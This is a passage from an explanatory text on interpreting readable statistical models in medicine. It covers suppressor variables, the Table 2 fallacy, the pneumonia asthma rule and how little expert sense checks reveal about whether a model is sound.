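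Statisticians often measure each feature in standard deviations, which makes coefficients easier to compare but also makes them depend on who is in the data. If a score rises by 0.1 for each year of age, its age coefficient is 2 among patients whose ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, but 0.5 in a retirement home where the standard deviation is 5 years.

When a model multiplies two features together, the coefficient of each also depends on where the other's zero is set. Suppose a score adds 2 points for fast breathing in a 40-year-old, and another 0.1 for each year above that. The coefficient of fast breathing is +2 if the developers count age from 40, but −2 if they count from birth, because 2 + 0.1 × (age − 40) is the same as −2 + 0.1 × age. The predictions are the same either way. The −2 applies only to a patient aged zero, but a reader might conclude from it that fast breathing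 is a good sign.

In logistic regression, a coefficient changes the odds, so its effect on the risk varies from patient to patient. A coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, which raises one patient's risk from 1 to 2 per cent and another's from 50 to 67 per cent.

### The company a feature keeps

As Lipton warned, adding a feature to a model can change the coefficients of the others. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* analyses Edward Simpson's example of 52 patients. Half of the treated patients died and so did half of the untreated ones, so a regression on treatment alone gives it a coefficient of zero. But within each sex, the death rate was about 4 points lower with treatment. Among the men, 5 of 13 treated patients died, against 3 of 7 untreated, and among the women, 15 of 27 against 3 of 5. A regression that includes sex therefore gives treatment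 a coefficient of about −0.04. The overall death rates were equal because women were more likely to receive the treatment and also more likely to die (56 per cent, against 40 per cent of men). Both coefficients are correct, but the first compares all treated patients with all untreated ones, while the second compares patients of the same sex.

When two features are strongly correlated, a coefficient can even have the opposite sign from the feature's association with the outcome. Suppose a hospital predicts how long patients will stay from two blood tests of kidney function, A and B, and measures everything in standard deviations. Taken separately, one more unit of A goes with a stay 0.5 units longer, and one more unit of B with a stay 0.4 units longer. The correlation between the tests is 0.9. In a regression with both tests, the coefficient of B is

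(0.4 − 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.9²) = −0.26

and the coefficient of A is 0.74. Patients with high values of B stay longer, yet B has a negative coefficient. The reason is that A already accounts for most of what B would indicate, and among patients with the same value of A, those with a higher B go home slightly earlier. A doctor who knows that a high B is a bad sign may suspect a mistake, but there is none.

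The sign of B's coefficient is also unstable. If B's separate association with the length of stay were 0.46 instead of 0.4, its coefficient would be +0.05. With 100 patients, the 95 per cent interval for the coefficient runs from about −0.66 to +0.13, so another sample could easily give the opposite sign. The predictions would hardly change, because the tests rise and fall together and A's coefficient would shrink as B's grew. Correlated features are one source of the large Rashomon sets that Breiman and Rudin describe.

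In logistic regression, leaving out a feature can change the other features' coefficients even if it is uncorrelated with them. Suppose fast breathing multiplies every patient's odds of dying by 4. Half of the patients who breathe fast, and half of those who breathe normally, have a condition that raises the risk of dying under normal breathing from 20 to 80 per cent. Fast breathing raises the risk from 20 to 50 per cent in patients without the condition and from 80 to 94 per cent in those with it, so the average risk rises from 50 to 72 per cent. In a model that leaves out the condition, fast breathing therefore multiplies the odds by only 2.6, and its coefficient is 0.95 instead of 1.39. Westreich and Greenland avoid this complication by assuming that the outcome is rare.

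### A useful feature unrelated to the outcome

A feature can have a large coefficient even if it has no association with the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, begin with an example from brain research. One sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the patient's heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best linear model has coefficients of 1 and −1. Someone who used the coefficients to locate the signal would think that both sensors recorded it equally strongly. The heartbeat reading is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical association with the outcome but improves prediction by removing noise from another feature.

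It is also unclear in what sense this model "uses" the heartbeat. Changing only the number in the heartbeat column would change the output, but if the patient's heart actually beat harder, both readings would rise together and the output would stay the same.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out a more realistic version, in which the features share only part of their noise. The outcome z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

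x₁ = z + η₁

x₂ = η₂

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed with mean zero, variances s₁² and s₂², and correlation c. Since η₂ is independent of z, so is x₂, and a model that used only x₂ would do no better than a coin toss.

To combine the features, let the model predict +1 whenever x₁ − k·x₂ is positive. This quantity equals z plus some leftover noise, η₁ − k·η₂, and the model makes the fewest mistakes when the variance of the leftover noise is smallest. That variance is

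s₁² − 2k·c·s₁·s₂ + k²·s₂²

It is smallest at k = c·s₁/s₂, where it equals s₁²(1 − c²), so the best weights are proportional to (1, −c·s₁/s₂). No other rule, however complex, does better in this set-up.

Wilming and colleagues illustrate the case with s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5. If the correlation is 0.8, then k = 0.8 × 0.894 / 0.707, or about 1.01. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, and the feature that is independent of the outcome has the slightly larger weight in absolute value.

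With x₁ alone, the model is wrong when the noise is large enough to push the reading from +1 or −1 across zero. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.894, so zero is 1.12 standard deviations away, and the model is right in 86.8 per cent of cases. With both features, the leftover noise has a variance of 0.8 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.288 and a standard deviation of 0.537. Zero is then 1.86 standard deviations away, and the model is right in 96.9 per cent of cases.

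Suppose, for example, that z is +1, η₁ is −1.3 and η₂ is −1. Then x₁ is −0.3, and a model that used only x₁ would wrongly predict −1. But x₂ is −1, which indicates that the noise is lowering both features. Subtracting 1.01 × (−1) from x₁ gives 0.71, so the model that uses both features correctly predicts +1.

An expert who knew that x₂ had nothing to do with the outcome might delete it from the model. Accuracy would then fall by ten percentage points, and errors in 1,000 cases would rise from about 31 to about 132.

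Still, the gain depends on the noise staying correlated. If someone applied the same weights to data in which the noise terms were independent, x₂ would add noise instead of removing it, and accuracy would fall to 81 per cent, lower than with x₁ alone. An expert would have good reason to drop x₂ if they expected the link between the two sensors to break, but not just because x₂ has no association with the outcome.

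The sign of a suppressor's weight is no more informative than its size. If c were −0.8, the weight of x₂ would be positive. Haufe and colleagues give an example in which the uninformative sensor has a positive weight twice as large as the informative one's. Including the uninformative sensor raises the correlation between the model's output and the outcome from 0.83 to 0.92.

In medicine, age can play the same role. In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, although normal blood pressure rises with age. Suppose the normal reading is 120 at age 40 and rises half a point each year after that, and the disease adds 15. A reading of 135 is then suspicious in a 40-year-old and normal in a 70-year-old. A good model subtracts half a point for each year of age, so age gets a negative coefficient. A doctor might conclude that old age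 protects against the disease, which is in fact equally common at all ages. Without age, the model would raise false alarms about older patients and miss the disease in younger ones.

If the normal level of a blood marker differs between men and women, a model that uses the marker may need a coefficient for sex to correct for the difference, even if the disease is equally common in both. A regulator who finds a coefficient for sex in a hiring model may suspect discrimination. She may be right, or the coefficient may correct for a difference between the sexes that distorts another feature but is unrelated to how well people work. She would have to examine the data to find out.

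### From weights to patterns

Whether misleading weights matter depends on what the reader wants to know. Haufe and colleagues contrast engineers building a device that lets paralysed patients communicate through brain signals with a surgeon deciding where to cut. The engineers need accurate decoding and can ignore what the weights look like. A surgeon who relied on the weights might remove the wrong tissue.

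For the surgeon's purpose, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into what they call a pattern, which indicates how strongly the signal is present in each feature. To compute it, one multiplies the covariance matrix of the features by the weights and divides by the variance of the model's output. For a model with one output, the entry for feature j is

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, output) / Var(output)

In the example above, with weights of 1 and −1.012, x₁ has a variance of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, x₂ has a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is c·s₁·s₂ = 0.506. Multiplying gives

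for x₁: 1.8 − 1.012 × 0.506 = 1.288

for x₂: 0.506 − 1.012 × 0.5 = 0

The output has a variance of 1 + 0.288 = 1.288, so the pattern is (1, 0). These are the amounts of z that went into the two features.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated recordings from 64 sensors arranged in a square. They put a weak signal in two corners and a strong disturbance in one of those corners and in a third. Over 100 simulated datasets, the weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true locations of the signal, while the patterns reached 0.96 or more. Large weights appeared consistently across the datasets in the third corner, which had the disturbance but no signal, and a significance test would have confirmed that they differed from zero. A penalty that sets many weights to zero, which researchers often use to make a model readable, raised the correlation to 0.65 but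 still left large weights in that corner.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that such examples had unusually weak signals. They took a recording from electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient and added an artificial signal to some of its 38 usable channels in about half of the trials. They trained two kinds of linear model to tell the trials apart. Channels without the signal rarely had one of the ten largest weights, and did so least often when the signal was strong and widespread. They conclude that weights can sometimes stand in for the signal, but admit that it is hard to know when. A researcher would have to know how strong and widespread the signal was, which may be what she is reading the weights to find out.

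The pattern transformation also has limits, most of which Haufe and colleagues acknowledge. If the model fails to remove some of the noise, features that contain only noise will show up in the pattern. If two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will include features that reflect only the other. In ordinary least-squares regression, each feature's value in the pattern is proportional to its covariance with the outcome, so a researcher could get the same information without fitting the model. Someone who has the model's formula but not the data cannot compute a pattern.

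Considering each feature by itself can mislead. Among Simpson's patients, treatment did not covary with death overall, so its entry in the pattern is zero, even though treated patients did better within each sex. If sex was the only relevant difference between the treated and the untreated, a doctor deciding whom to treat should use the coefficient rather than the pattern.

In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) fit a linear approximation to a non-linear model around each case and transform the approximation's weights in a similar way. The method needs enough representative training data close to the case.

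### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists often use regression to estimate the effect of one possible cause of disease, which they call the exposure. They include other features to adjust for differences between exposed and unexposed people. Table 2 of an epidemiology article often lists the coefficients of all the features. Reading every coefficient in that table as the same kind of causal effect is a mistake that Westreich and Greenland named the Table 2 fallacy.

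Their example concerns the effect of HIV infection on the risk of a stroke within ten years. They suppose that smoking makes infection more likely, perhaps by weakening the immune system, and also causes strokes in other ways. Leaving age aside for the moment, the causal diagram looks like this, with each arrow running from a cause to its effect:

```
smoking ───→ HIV infection ───→ stroke
   │                              ↑
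   └──────────────────────────────┘
```

The regression has to include smoking, or the HIV coefficient would include strokes that smoking caused. Suppose that smoking directly adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a stroke, that HIV infection adds 5, and that smoking raises the chance of infection by 10 points. The regression then gives HIV a coefficient of 5, which is its whole effect. It gives smoking a coefficient of 2, although taking up smoking adds 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 points to a person's risk. The smoking coefficient leaves out the half point that comes from extra infections because the regression holds infection fixed.

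DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, lecture notes on the website of a program for drawing causal diagrams, warns that a feature's direct effect may even have the opposite sign to its total effect. For example, a drug might prevent 3 deaths in every hundred patients by lowering their blood pressure and cause 1 death through a side effect. A regression that includes blood pressure after treatment would give the drug a coefficient of +1 percentage point on the risk of death, although the drug prevents 2 deaths per hundred overall.

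Suppose also that poverty, which was not measured, makes people more likely to smoke and causes strokes in other ways. The HIV coefficient remains correct, because poverty is linked to HIV only through smoking, which the regression holds fixed. But the smoking coefficient now includes some of the harm that poverty does.

The age coefficient is also biased, though less obviously. Suppose older people and poorer people both smoke more. A young smoker is then more likely to be poor than an old smoker, since his age doesn't help to explain why he smokes. Among people who smoke equally, the younger ones therefore tend to be poorer, so the age coefficient includes some of the effect of poverty, and the regression's output would not show this.

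Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the coefficient of the exposure, or fitting a separate regression for each cause of interest. If there is no hidden cause such as poverty, a regression that includes age but not HIV estimates the total effect of smoking, and one that includes only age estimates the total effect of age. *Reflection on modern methods* likewise advises that a different exposure generally requires a different model.

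A causal diagram shows which features each regression needs, but people have to draw the diagram from what they know about the subject. *What question are we trying to answer?*, a paper on veterinary research, points out that an algorithm cannot tell whether a feature is a common cause, an intermediate step or a common effect. A reader who relies on a wrong diagram will misinterpret the coefficient.

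The fallacy is still common despite the warning, according to *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, which illustrates the problem with records of almost 3 million births in California. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, advises against reporting the coefficients of the adjusting features at all.

A model built only for prediction is even harder to read causally. Epidemiologists choose features so that at least one coefficient measures an effect, but the developers of a hospital score choose features that improve its predictions, so the score may have no such coefficient. This is not a fault if the hospital only wants to know who is at risk. If smokers have more strokes partly because they are poorer, a smoking coefficient that includes the effect of poverty improves the score's predictions.

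### What trust the exact calculation supports

Defenders of readable models can reply that a coefficient accurately describes what the model computes, and that the mistake is to treat it as a description of the patients. They are right, and knowing the calculation is useful. A doctor who has read the toy score can tell that a ten-year error in an older patient's recorded age shifts the risk by exactly 1 point, and that nobody needs to measure a feature whose coefficient is zero. She can also calculate the score for a 110-year-old, even if the records contain no such patient, and decide whether she believes it.

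A reader can learn more from a coefficient if she knows how the data arose. A cardiologist who knows that blood pressure rises with age can understand why age has a negative coefficient. Haufe and colleagues accept that this work is easier when a model has fewer features to investigate. They also recommend that people state what they want to know before choosing a method. A developer who wants to drop unused features can use the coefficients. A doctor who worries that a feature has no biological relevance, or a regulator who worries about discrimination, also needs to know how the features and the outcome are related.

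The formula alone does not contain that information. Weights of 1 and −1.01 are the best ones for the suppressor example, but they are also the best ones for a population in which the noise terms are independent and x₂ averages −0.63 when the outcome is +1 and +0.63 when it is −1. There, x₂ really is associated with the outcome, and its negative weight means what it appears to mean. With the same variances as before, the formula performs as follows:

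| Noise in the two features | x₂ and the outcome | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated at 0.8 | Unrelated | 97% |
| Independent | Associated | 92% |
| Independent | Unrelated | 81% |

In Shen's terms, the coefficients are excellent evidence for a contract about the calculation, such as a promise that fast breathing never adds more than 3 points to a patient's risk. A contract about correct predictions needs evidence of how often the model will be wrong, and the coefficients don't show whether that is 3 times in a hundred or 19.

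## What a check that a model makes sense tests

In a sense check, a doctor reads the toy hospital score and accepts or rejects it by comparing it with what she already believes. She knows that older patients die more often, so a positive coefficient for age looks right to her.

People may check that a model makes sense to find mistakes in the data or code, or to confirm that experts agree with the model. They may also want to know whether its patterns will hold in another hospital and whether it suits the decision they have in mind. The check directly tests whether experts agree with the model, but it reveals the other faults only if they make the model look wrong to the person reading it.

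### Which faults a reader can see

Gross programming mistakes are the easiest to find because rough medical knowledge is enough to catch them. With the misprinted age coefficient described earlier, an 80-year-old gets 40 points for age instead of 4, and any doctor will object. If someone swaps the codes for death and survival, almost every sign reverses and cancer seems to protect patients.

A leaked outcome can be harder to see. This is information in the data that nobody could have had when the prediction was due, often because the outcome itself produced it. A feature called "moved to the hospice" would be an obvious leak, but a sensible feature can also contain one. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, using their condition on arrival. However, for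 each finding, the database held the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours in hospital. If a patient arrived with normal blood pressure and collapsed the next day, the model would receive the low reading from the collapse. A doctor reading the model would see that very low blood pressure raises the risk, and would approve. She would have to read the description of the data to discover the leak.

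Whether a pattern will hold elsewhere depends on why it exists. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues built a readable model of which patients would return to hospital within thirty days of going home. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. The drop looks odd, but many of those patients come once or twice a week for dialysis and so receive regular care. A doctor who knows this can foresee that the pattern may mislead at a hospital whose dialysis patients attend a separate clinic, but a doctor who only judges whether the pattern seems reasonable can't.

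The same model may suit one decision and be dangerous for another, so a reader cannot tell from the model alone whether it suits a given decision. The best-known example in the literature on readable models is the pneumonia model that Caruana describes in his talks.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to lower the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying patients who could safely recover at home. They had records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11 per cent of them died in hospital. Medical experts chose 46 features. The researchers then fitted eight kinds of model to the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

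For each model, Cooper and colleagues took the patients with the lowest predicted risk of death and counted how many had died. Among the 30 per cent ranked safest by any model, fewer than 1.5 per cent had died. Whether they took the safest 10 per cent or the safest 60 per cent, no two models' death rates differed by more than 1 percentage point. They estimated that a future study would need about 450,000 cases on average to show a significant difference between logistic regression and one of the other methods.

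Caruana and colleagues describe the neural networks as the most accurate models in the project. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network scored much higher than logistic regression, 0.86 against 0.77, on the ranking measure that Lin and colleagues used for reoffenders. On the 14,199 patients above, the gap was only about 0.02. The team considered a clinical trial of the neural network but decided against it because of something they had seen in another model.

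That model was a set of if-then rules produced by a learning program. On one dataset, the program produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule at their next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

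Neither account gives figures for how many asthmatics went to intensive care, so the explanation rests on the doctors' judgement. Hospitals may instead have admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia, which would also make them look safer than other inpatients. Under either explanation, the rule is true of the records but is weak evidence about asthmatics whom doctors send home.

Suppose that 20 per cent of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if sent home, but only 6 per cent die with intensive care, compared with 11 per cent of all pneumonia patients in hospital. The hospital's records show the 6 per cent rate, so a model that fits them accurately gives asthmatics a below-average risk. If the hospital then sends low-risk patients home, asthmatics lose the treatment that lowered their risk, and their death rate rises from 6 to 20 per cent.

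A test on held-back records cannot reveal this, because the asthmatics in those records had intensive care too. A safer model would score worse on it. Suppose the test data include 400 asthmatics, of whom 24 died and 80 would have died at home. A model that predicts 24 deaths looks perfect, while one that predicts 80 looks badly wrong.

The team assumed that the neural network had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without the asthmatics. According to Caruana and colleagues, they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with it. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, in which case the network would recommend sending them home. The team used logistic regression instead. It also gave asthma a negative coefficient, but they could see and change it.

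Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with an additive model of the 46 features, plus coloured maps of the joint effects of ten pairs of features. It ranked patients slightly better (0.857) than a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843). As before, patients with asthma got a lower predicted risk. So did patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody in the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

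An expert can repair the additive model by erasing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Erasing it gives an asthmatic the same risk as an otherwise similar patient without asthma, which is still too low if the doctors are right about asthma. If the term is redrawn, someone has to choose how much to raise the risk. Adding 0.5 to the term would raise a 10 per cent risk to about 15 per cent, and adding 1 would raise it to about 23 per cent. The records can't show which is right, since every patient in them was in hospital. Caruana warns that removing the variable from the data doesn't solve the problem either. A likely reason is that related features, such as wheezing, would partly take its place.

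### What caught the error

Supporters of readable models can fairly cite this case, because a person noticed the danger by reading one rule. Good test results had not revealed it and could not have. The later model also revealed similar patterns for chest pain and lung disease that nobody was looking for. Someone reading a model can notice a problem in a particular group of patients without having thought of that group first, as a tester must.

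Nevertheless, the rule correctly described the records, and the doctors recognised the danger only because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. A reader without this knowledge might have concluded that asthma protects people. Caruana accepts that an insurance company deciding how much money to set aside would want the asthma rule, because it makes the forecast of deaths more accurate. The mistake was using a prediction about patients in hospital to decide whom to admit.

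The researchers could see that fault without reading any rule. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, a 1995 paper by Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues about the program that learned the rules, lists asthma among the features but does not report the asthma rule. It does state that the database contains only inpatients, so any model built from it depends on assuming that patients who do well in hospital would do no worse at home. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of at most about 1 per cent among patients labelled low-risk. At the setting that met this requirement, the rules labelled 1,521 test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died. That is good evidence about patients treated in hospital, but it doesn't show how many of the 1,521 would have died at home. Ambrosino and colleagues planned to evaluate the chosen model on a second study that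 included outpatients. Cooper and colleagues likewise called for careful validation, preferably with randomised trials, before anyone relied on such predictions.

The rule also attracted attention only because its direction was wrong. Suppose intensive care had lowered the asthmatics' death rate from 20 to 12 per cent instead of 6. Their risk in the records would then be slightly above the average of 11, the coefficient would probably be positive, and a doctor would approve of it. Yet the model would still predict 12 deaths per hundred asthmatics, when 20 would die if they were sent home. The same problem can affect every group that hospitals treat more intensively, such as patients with very low blood pressure. The sense check couldn't pick out groups in which treatment had weakened the expected pattern without reversing it.

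The team might have avoided some of this by predicting something other than death. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, also counted severe complications and admission to intensive care as bad outcomes. With this target, an asthmatic who survives in intensive care counts as a patient who needed the hospital. But a model that predicts admission to intensive care partly predicts what doctors usually do. If they send every asthmatic there, however mild the case, asthma will look like a sign of severe illness. When deciding who can go home, though, overestimating an asthmatic's risk is safer than underestimating it.

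The researchers could have found the pattern without a readable model by switching asthma on and off in real patient records and watching how the neural network's prediction changed. They could have done this for all 46 features without suspecting any in advance, although checking every pair would have meant 1,035 comparisons. The readable model saved them this work, but they still needed the doctors to tell them which results were alarming.

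The rules were not especially readable as a whole, either. Cooper and colleagues report that the program generated 738 rules and that the final sets contained 204 on average. The team could read a single rule, but the one they read made no sense to them.

### How much a pass is worth

The pneumonia case shows that a sense check can find a serious fault, but not how much confidence a model deserves when it passes. That depends on how often good and bad models pass. Call a model sound if it will succeed at its stated use. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the odds that the model is sound as follows:

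odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound)

If sound models pass this check twice as often as unsound ones, a pass doubles the odds that a model is sound. If both kinds pass equally often, a pass leaves those odds unchanged, however expert the checker is.

As an illustration, suppose that 70 per cent of the models that reach a hospital's review committee are sound. The committee's doctors pass 80 per cent of the sound models and 60 per cent of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

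| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 700 sound models | 560 | 140 |
| 300 unsound models | 180 | 120 |

Of the 740 models that pass, 560 are sound, so a pass raises the probability that a model is sound from 0.70 to about 0.76. Of the 260 that fail, 140 are sound, so a failure lowers it to about 0.54. A failure is the stronger evidence here, but a committee that rejected every model that failed would reject more sound models (140) than unsound ones (120).

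These pass rates are invented, but there are reasons to expect the real ones to be fairly close together in many cases. Developers fitted most unsound models to data from real patients, so these models use mostly sensible features in mostly sensible ways. Sound models also often contain something surprising. Researchers have tried to measure how well people find faults in models by planting some.

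The ratio also depends on the type of fault. If doctors would pass only 2 per cent of models with the misprinted age coefficient, but 80 per cent of models without it, a pass multiplies the odds against a misprint by 40. They would probably pass a model that used blood pressure from the patient's second day as readily as one that used blood pressure on arrival, so the ratio for that fault is close to 1. A pass therefore makes the misprint much less likely but barely changes the probability that the model uses second-day blood pressure.

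A second opinion helps if it is independent of the first. In the illustration, a second pass from an unrelated doctor with the same pass rates would raise the probability from 0.76 to about 0.81. But if the second doctor trained in the same place as the first and holds the same beliefs, she will usually pass whatever the first one passed, so her approval will add very little.

### True surprises and plausible mistakes

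A false alarm occurs when an expert rejects a model that would have worked. The heartbeat sensor that removes noise from a brain signal is one example, because it has a large weight although it contains none of that signal. The dialysis curve is another, and the pneumonia model's map for age and cancer may be a third. Among patients without cancer, the risk rises with age, as expected, but among patients with cancer it is highest in the youngest. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the youngest patients had uncured childhood cancers. If so, a doctor who changed the map to fit expectations would make the predictions worse.

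Experts can also explain surprises too easily. The pneumonia model's risk curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump reflects changes in activity and health insurance when people retire at about 65. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an accident of the data. They acknowledge that they don't know which details are real, but a less careful reader might accept the first explanation that came to mind. An expert who can explain any curve will approve sound and unsound models alike, so his approval is not evidence that a model is sound. He could guard against this by writing down the effects he expects, and their sizes, before he sees the model.

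A false pass occurs when a feature looks right but is wrong for the intended use. The pneumonia model includes blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. The risk curve rises once the level passes about 30, which agrees with medical knowledge. However, most patients have a recorded value of zero, which is impossible in a living person. The database recorded zero both when the result was normal and when the patient's notes didn't mention the test, and the model treats zero as a sign of low risk. This works in hospitals where doctors order the test for anyone who looks ill. In an overcrowded emergency department where nobody has time to order it, a dying patient would also get a zero, which would lower the predicted risk. A doctor who compares the curve with what she knows about kidneys will still approve of it. Shortcuts, patterns that predict well in training and test data but not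 in use, can look just as reasonable.

Reading the curve for heart rate did expose a related oddity. Caruana and colleagues noticed that 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and that nobody had a rate between 40 and 120. They concluded that the database coded normal rates as zero. Cooper and colleagues had already explained this coding in a 1997 note to their list of variables. The curve was useful because it led people to ask about a detail that was easy to overlook in the documentation.

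### Revising until the model looks right

The calculation above assumes that the committee reviews each model only once. In practice, developers whose model fails usually change it and try again. They may drop the feature that the doctors disliked, add another, or choose a different model that is about as accurate. If they continue until the doctors are satisfied, every model eventually passes, sound or unsound. Both pass rates are then 100 per cent and their ratio is 1, so a pass gives the hospital no evidence about whether the model is sound.

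If the developers revised the 260 models that failed by changing only what the doctors could see, 700 of the 1,000 models are still sound, and the probability that a model is sound is 0.70, the same as before any review. Someone who saw only the final version and took it for a first attempt would put the probability at 0.76. The error is larger when the check is more accurate. If doctors passed 90 per cent of sound models and 10 per cent of unsound ones, a pass at the first attempt would raise the probability to 0.95, but a pass after unlimited cosmetic revisions would still leave it at 0.70.

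Some revisions improve the model. Correcting a misprinted coefficient removes a real fault, and so does correcting faulty data, as Rudin's team did for the New York grid. Discarding a failed model and starting again with new records also helps. If a developer repeats this until a model passes, and each new attempt is as likely to be sound as the first, the final model has a 0.76 chance of being sound. But deleting a useful feature because its sign looks wrong can make a sound model unsound. The hospital therefore needs to know how many versions there were and what changed between them. It should also test the final version on patients whose records were not used in the revisions.

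Developers usually look for mistakes when a result surprises them. If they investigate only the surprising coefficients, they will find the errors that make the model look wrong but miss those that make it look right. The finished model will then agree with expert opinion more closely than the data justify.

### Building agreement into the model

In credit scoring, developers often guarantee a pass by putting the expectation into the training procedure. A monotonicity constraint requires the output to move in only one direction as a feature increases. For missed payments x, with all the other features held fixed, the constraint on predicted risk is

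risk(x) ≤ risk(x′) whenever x < x′

Suppose that 18 of 200 borrowers with two missed payments defaulted (9 per cent), as did 4 of 60 with three missed payments (7 per cent). An unconstrained model might give the second group a lower risk. But with only 60 people, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 3 to 16 per cent, and lenders have good reason to think that a third missed payment doesn't make a borrower safer. A simple constrained model pools the two groups and gives both a risk of 22/260, or 8.5 per cent. This is probably a better prediction for future borrowers. It also prevents another missed payment from improving a customer's score, which would be hard to defend to her.

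If the expectation is wrong, the constraint removes useful information. In the earlier example of two kidney tests, the best model gave test B a coefficient of −0.26, even though patients with high values of B stay longer in hospital. If a developer forbids negative coefficients, B drops out, and the model explains 25 per cent of the variation in length of stay instead of 26.3 per cent. Some hospitals would accept this small loss for a model that causes fewer arguments. The loss from a constraint on the heartbeat sensor would be far larger.

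A constraint can also hide a problem. Suppose the pneumonia researchers had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk. Without that constraint, the records would give asthma a negative coefficient, so training would have set it to zero. The doctors would have seen no strange rule, and the model would have treated asthma as adding nothing to the risk of sending a patient home. Since every model trained under a constraint satisfies it, the fact that the finished model does so is no evidence that the model is sound.

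### Expert agreement as an official test

People who build simulations have long used a form of the sense check called face validity, in which they ask staff who know the real system whether the simulation and its results look reasonable. For a simulated emergency department, nurses might watch the queues and object that patients never wait so long for an X-ray. In a stricter version, the researchers mix real and simulated records and ask the nurses to tell them apart. Because the researchers know which records are real, this reduces the risk that a nurse will approve whatever she can explain. The test still can't show that the simulation will be right about a change the nurses have never seen, such as doubling the number of beds.

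Sousa, Paredes and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning models' assessment*, scored how well models agreed with clinical evidence and used the score as one of three measures of trust. They studied 1,544 patients with heart attacks or unstable angina at a hospital in Coimbra, Portugal, and predicted who would die within six months. For each model, they ranked eight features by importance using feature attributions, which score how much each feature contributed to the outputs. They then measured how closely the ranking matched that of GRACE, a points score that clinical guidelines recommend, with 1 meaning identical. For accuracy, they took the square root of the product of the percentage of deaths and the percentage of survivors that a model correctly identified.

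| Model | Agreement with GRACE | Accuracy on test patients |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1 | 72.1 |
| Rule-based model | 0.83 | 74.7 |
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 73.6 |
| Decision tree | 0.66 | 72.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.26 | 74.4 |

Naive Bayes, which multiplies together separate probabilities for each feature, agreed least with GRACE but predicted almost as well as the best model. GRACE, whose agreement was perfect because it was compared with itself, ranked second to last in accuracy. Results from five models on one hospital's records aren't enough to establish how agreement and accuracy are related in general, but they don't support using one as a sign of the other.

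The disagreement was also milder than 0.26 suggests. Sousa and colleagues examined the probabilities inside the naive Bayes model and found that they matched GRACE in direction, with older patients more likely to die, for example. The model differed mainly in how much weight it gave each feature, and ranked creatinine, a measure of kidney function, above age. A doctor checking the direction of each effect would have passed it. The team had built the rule-based model themselves and asked a clinical partner to confirm its rules, so some of its agreement was by design. The measure may still be useful, because GRACE comes from an international registry of patients, and a model that resembles it may work better in other hospitals than one fitted closely to data from Coimbra. Only a test in those hospitals could show this.

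Software can carry out some sense checks automatically. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks rules for selecting potentially harmful genetic variants. Experts label each piece of evidence by its purpose, its field of knowledge, its biological scale and the method that produced it, and state which kinds of evidence a rule may use. If a rule is supposed to rest on evidence about a particular variant but uses a measure of the whole gene, the program rejects it before anyone applies it to a patient. The same standard applies to rules written by people and by AI systems, and nobody can relax it after seeing an attractive result. However, a rule that uses only permitted evidence can still select the wrong variants. Bouzinier and colleagues demonstrated the system on a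 public dataset of 5.6 million variants and present it as a proof of concept that still needs testing in clinical fields.

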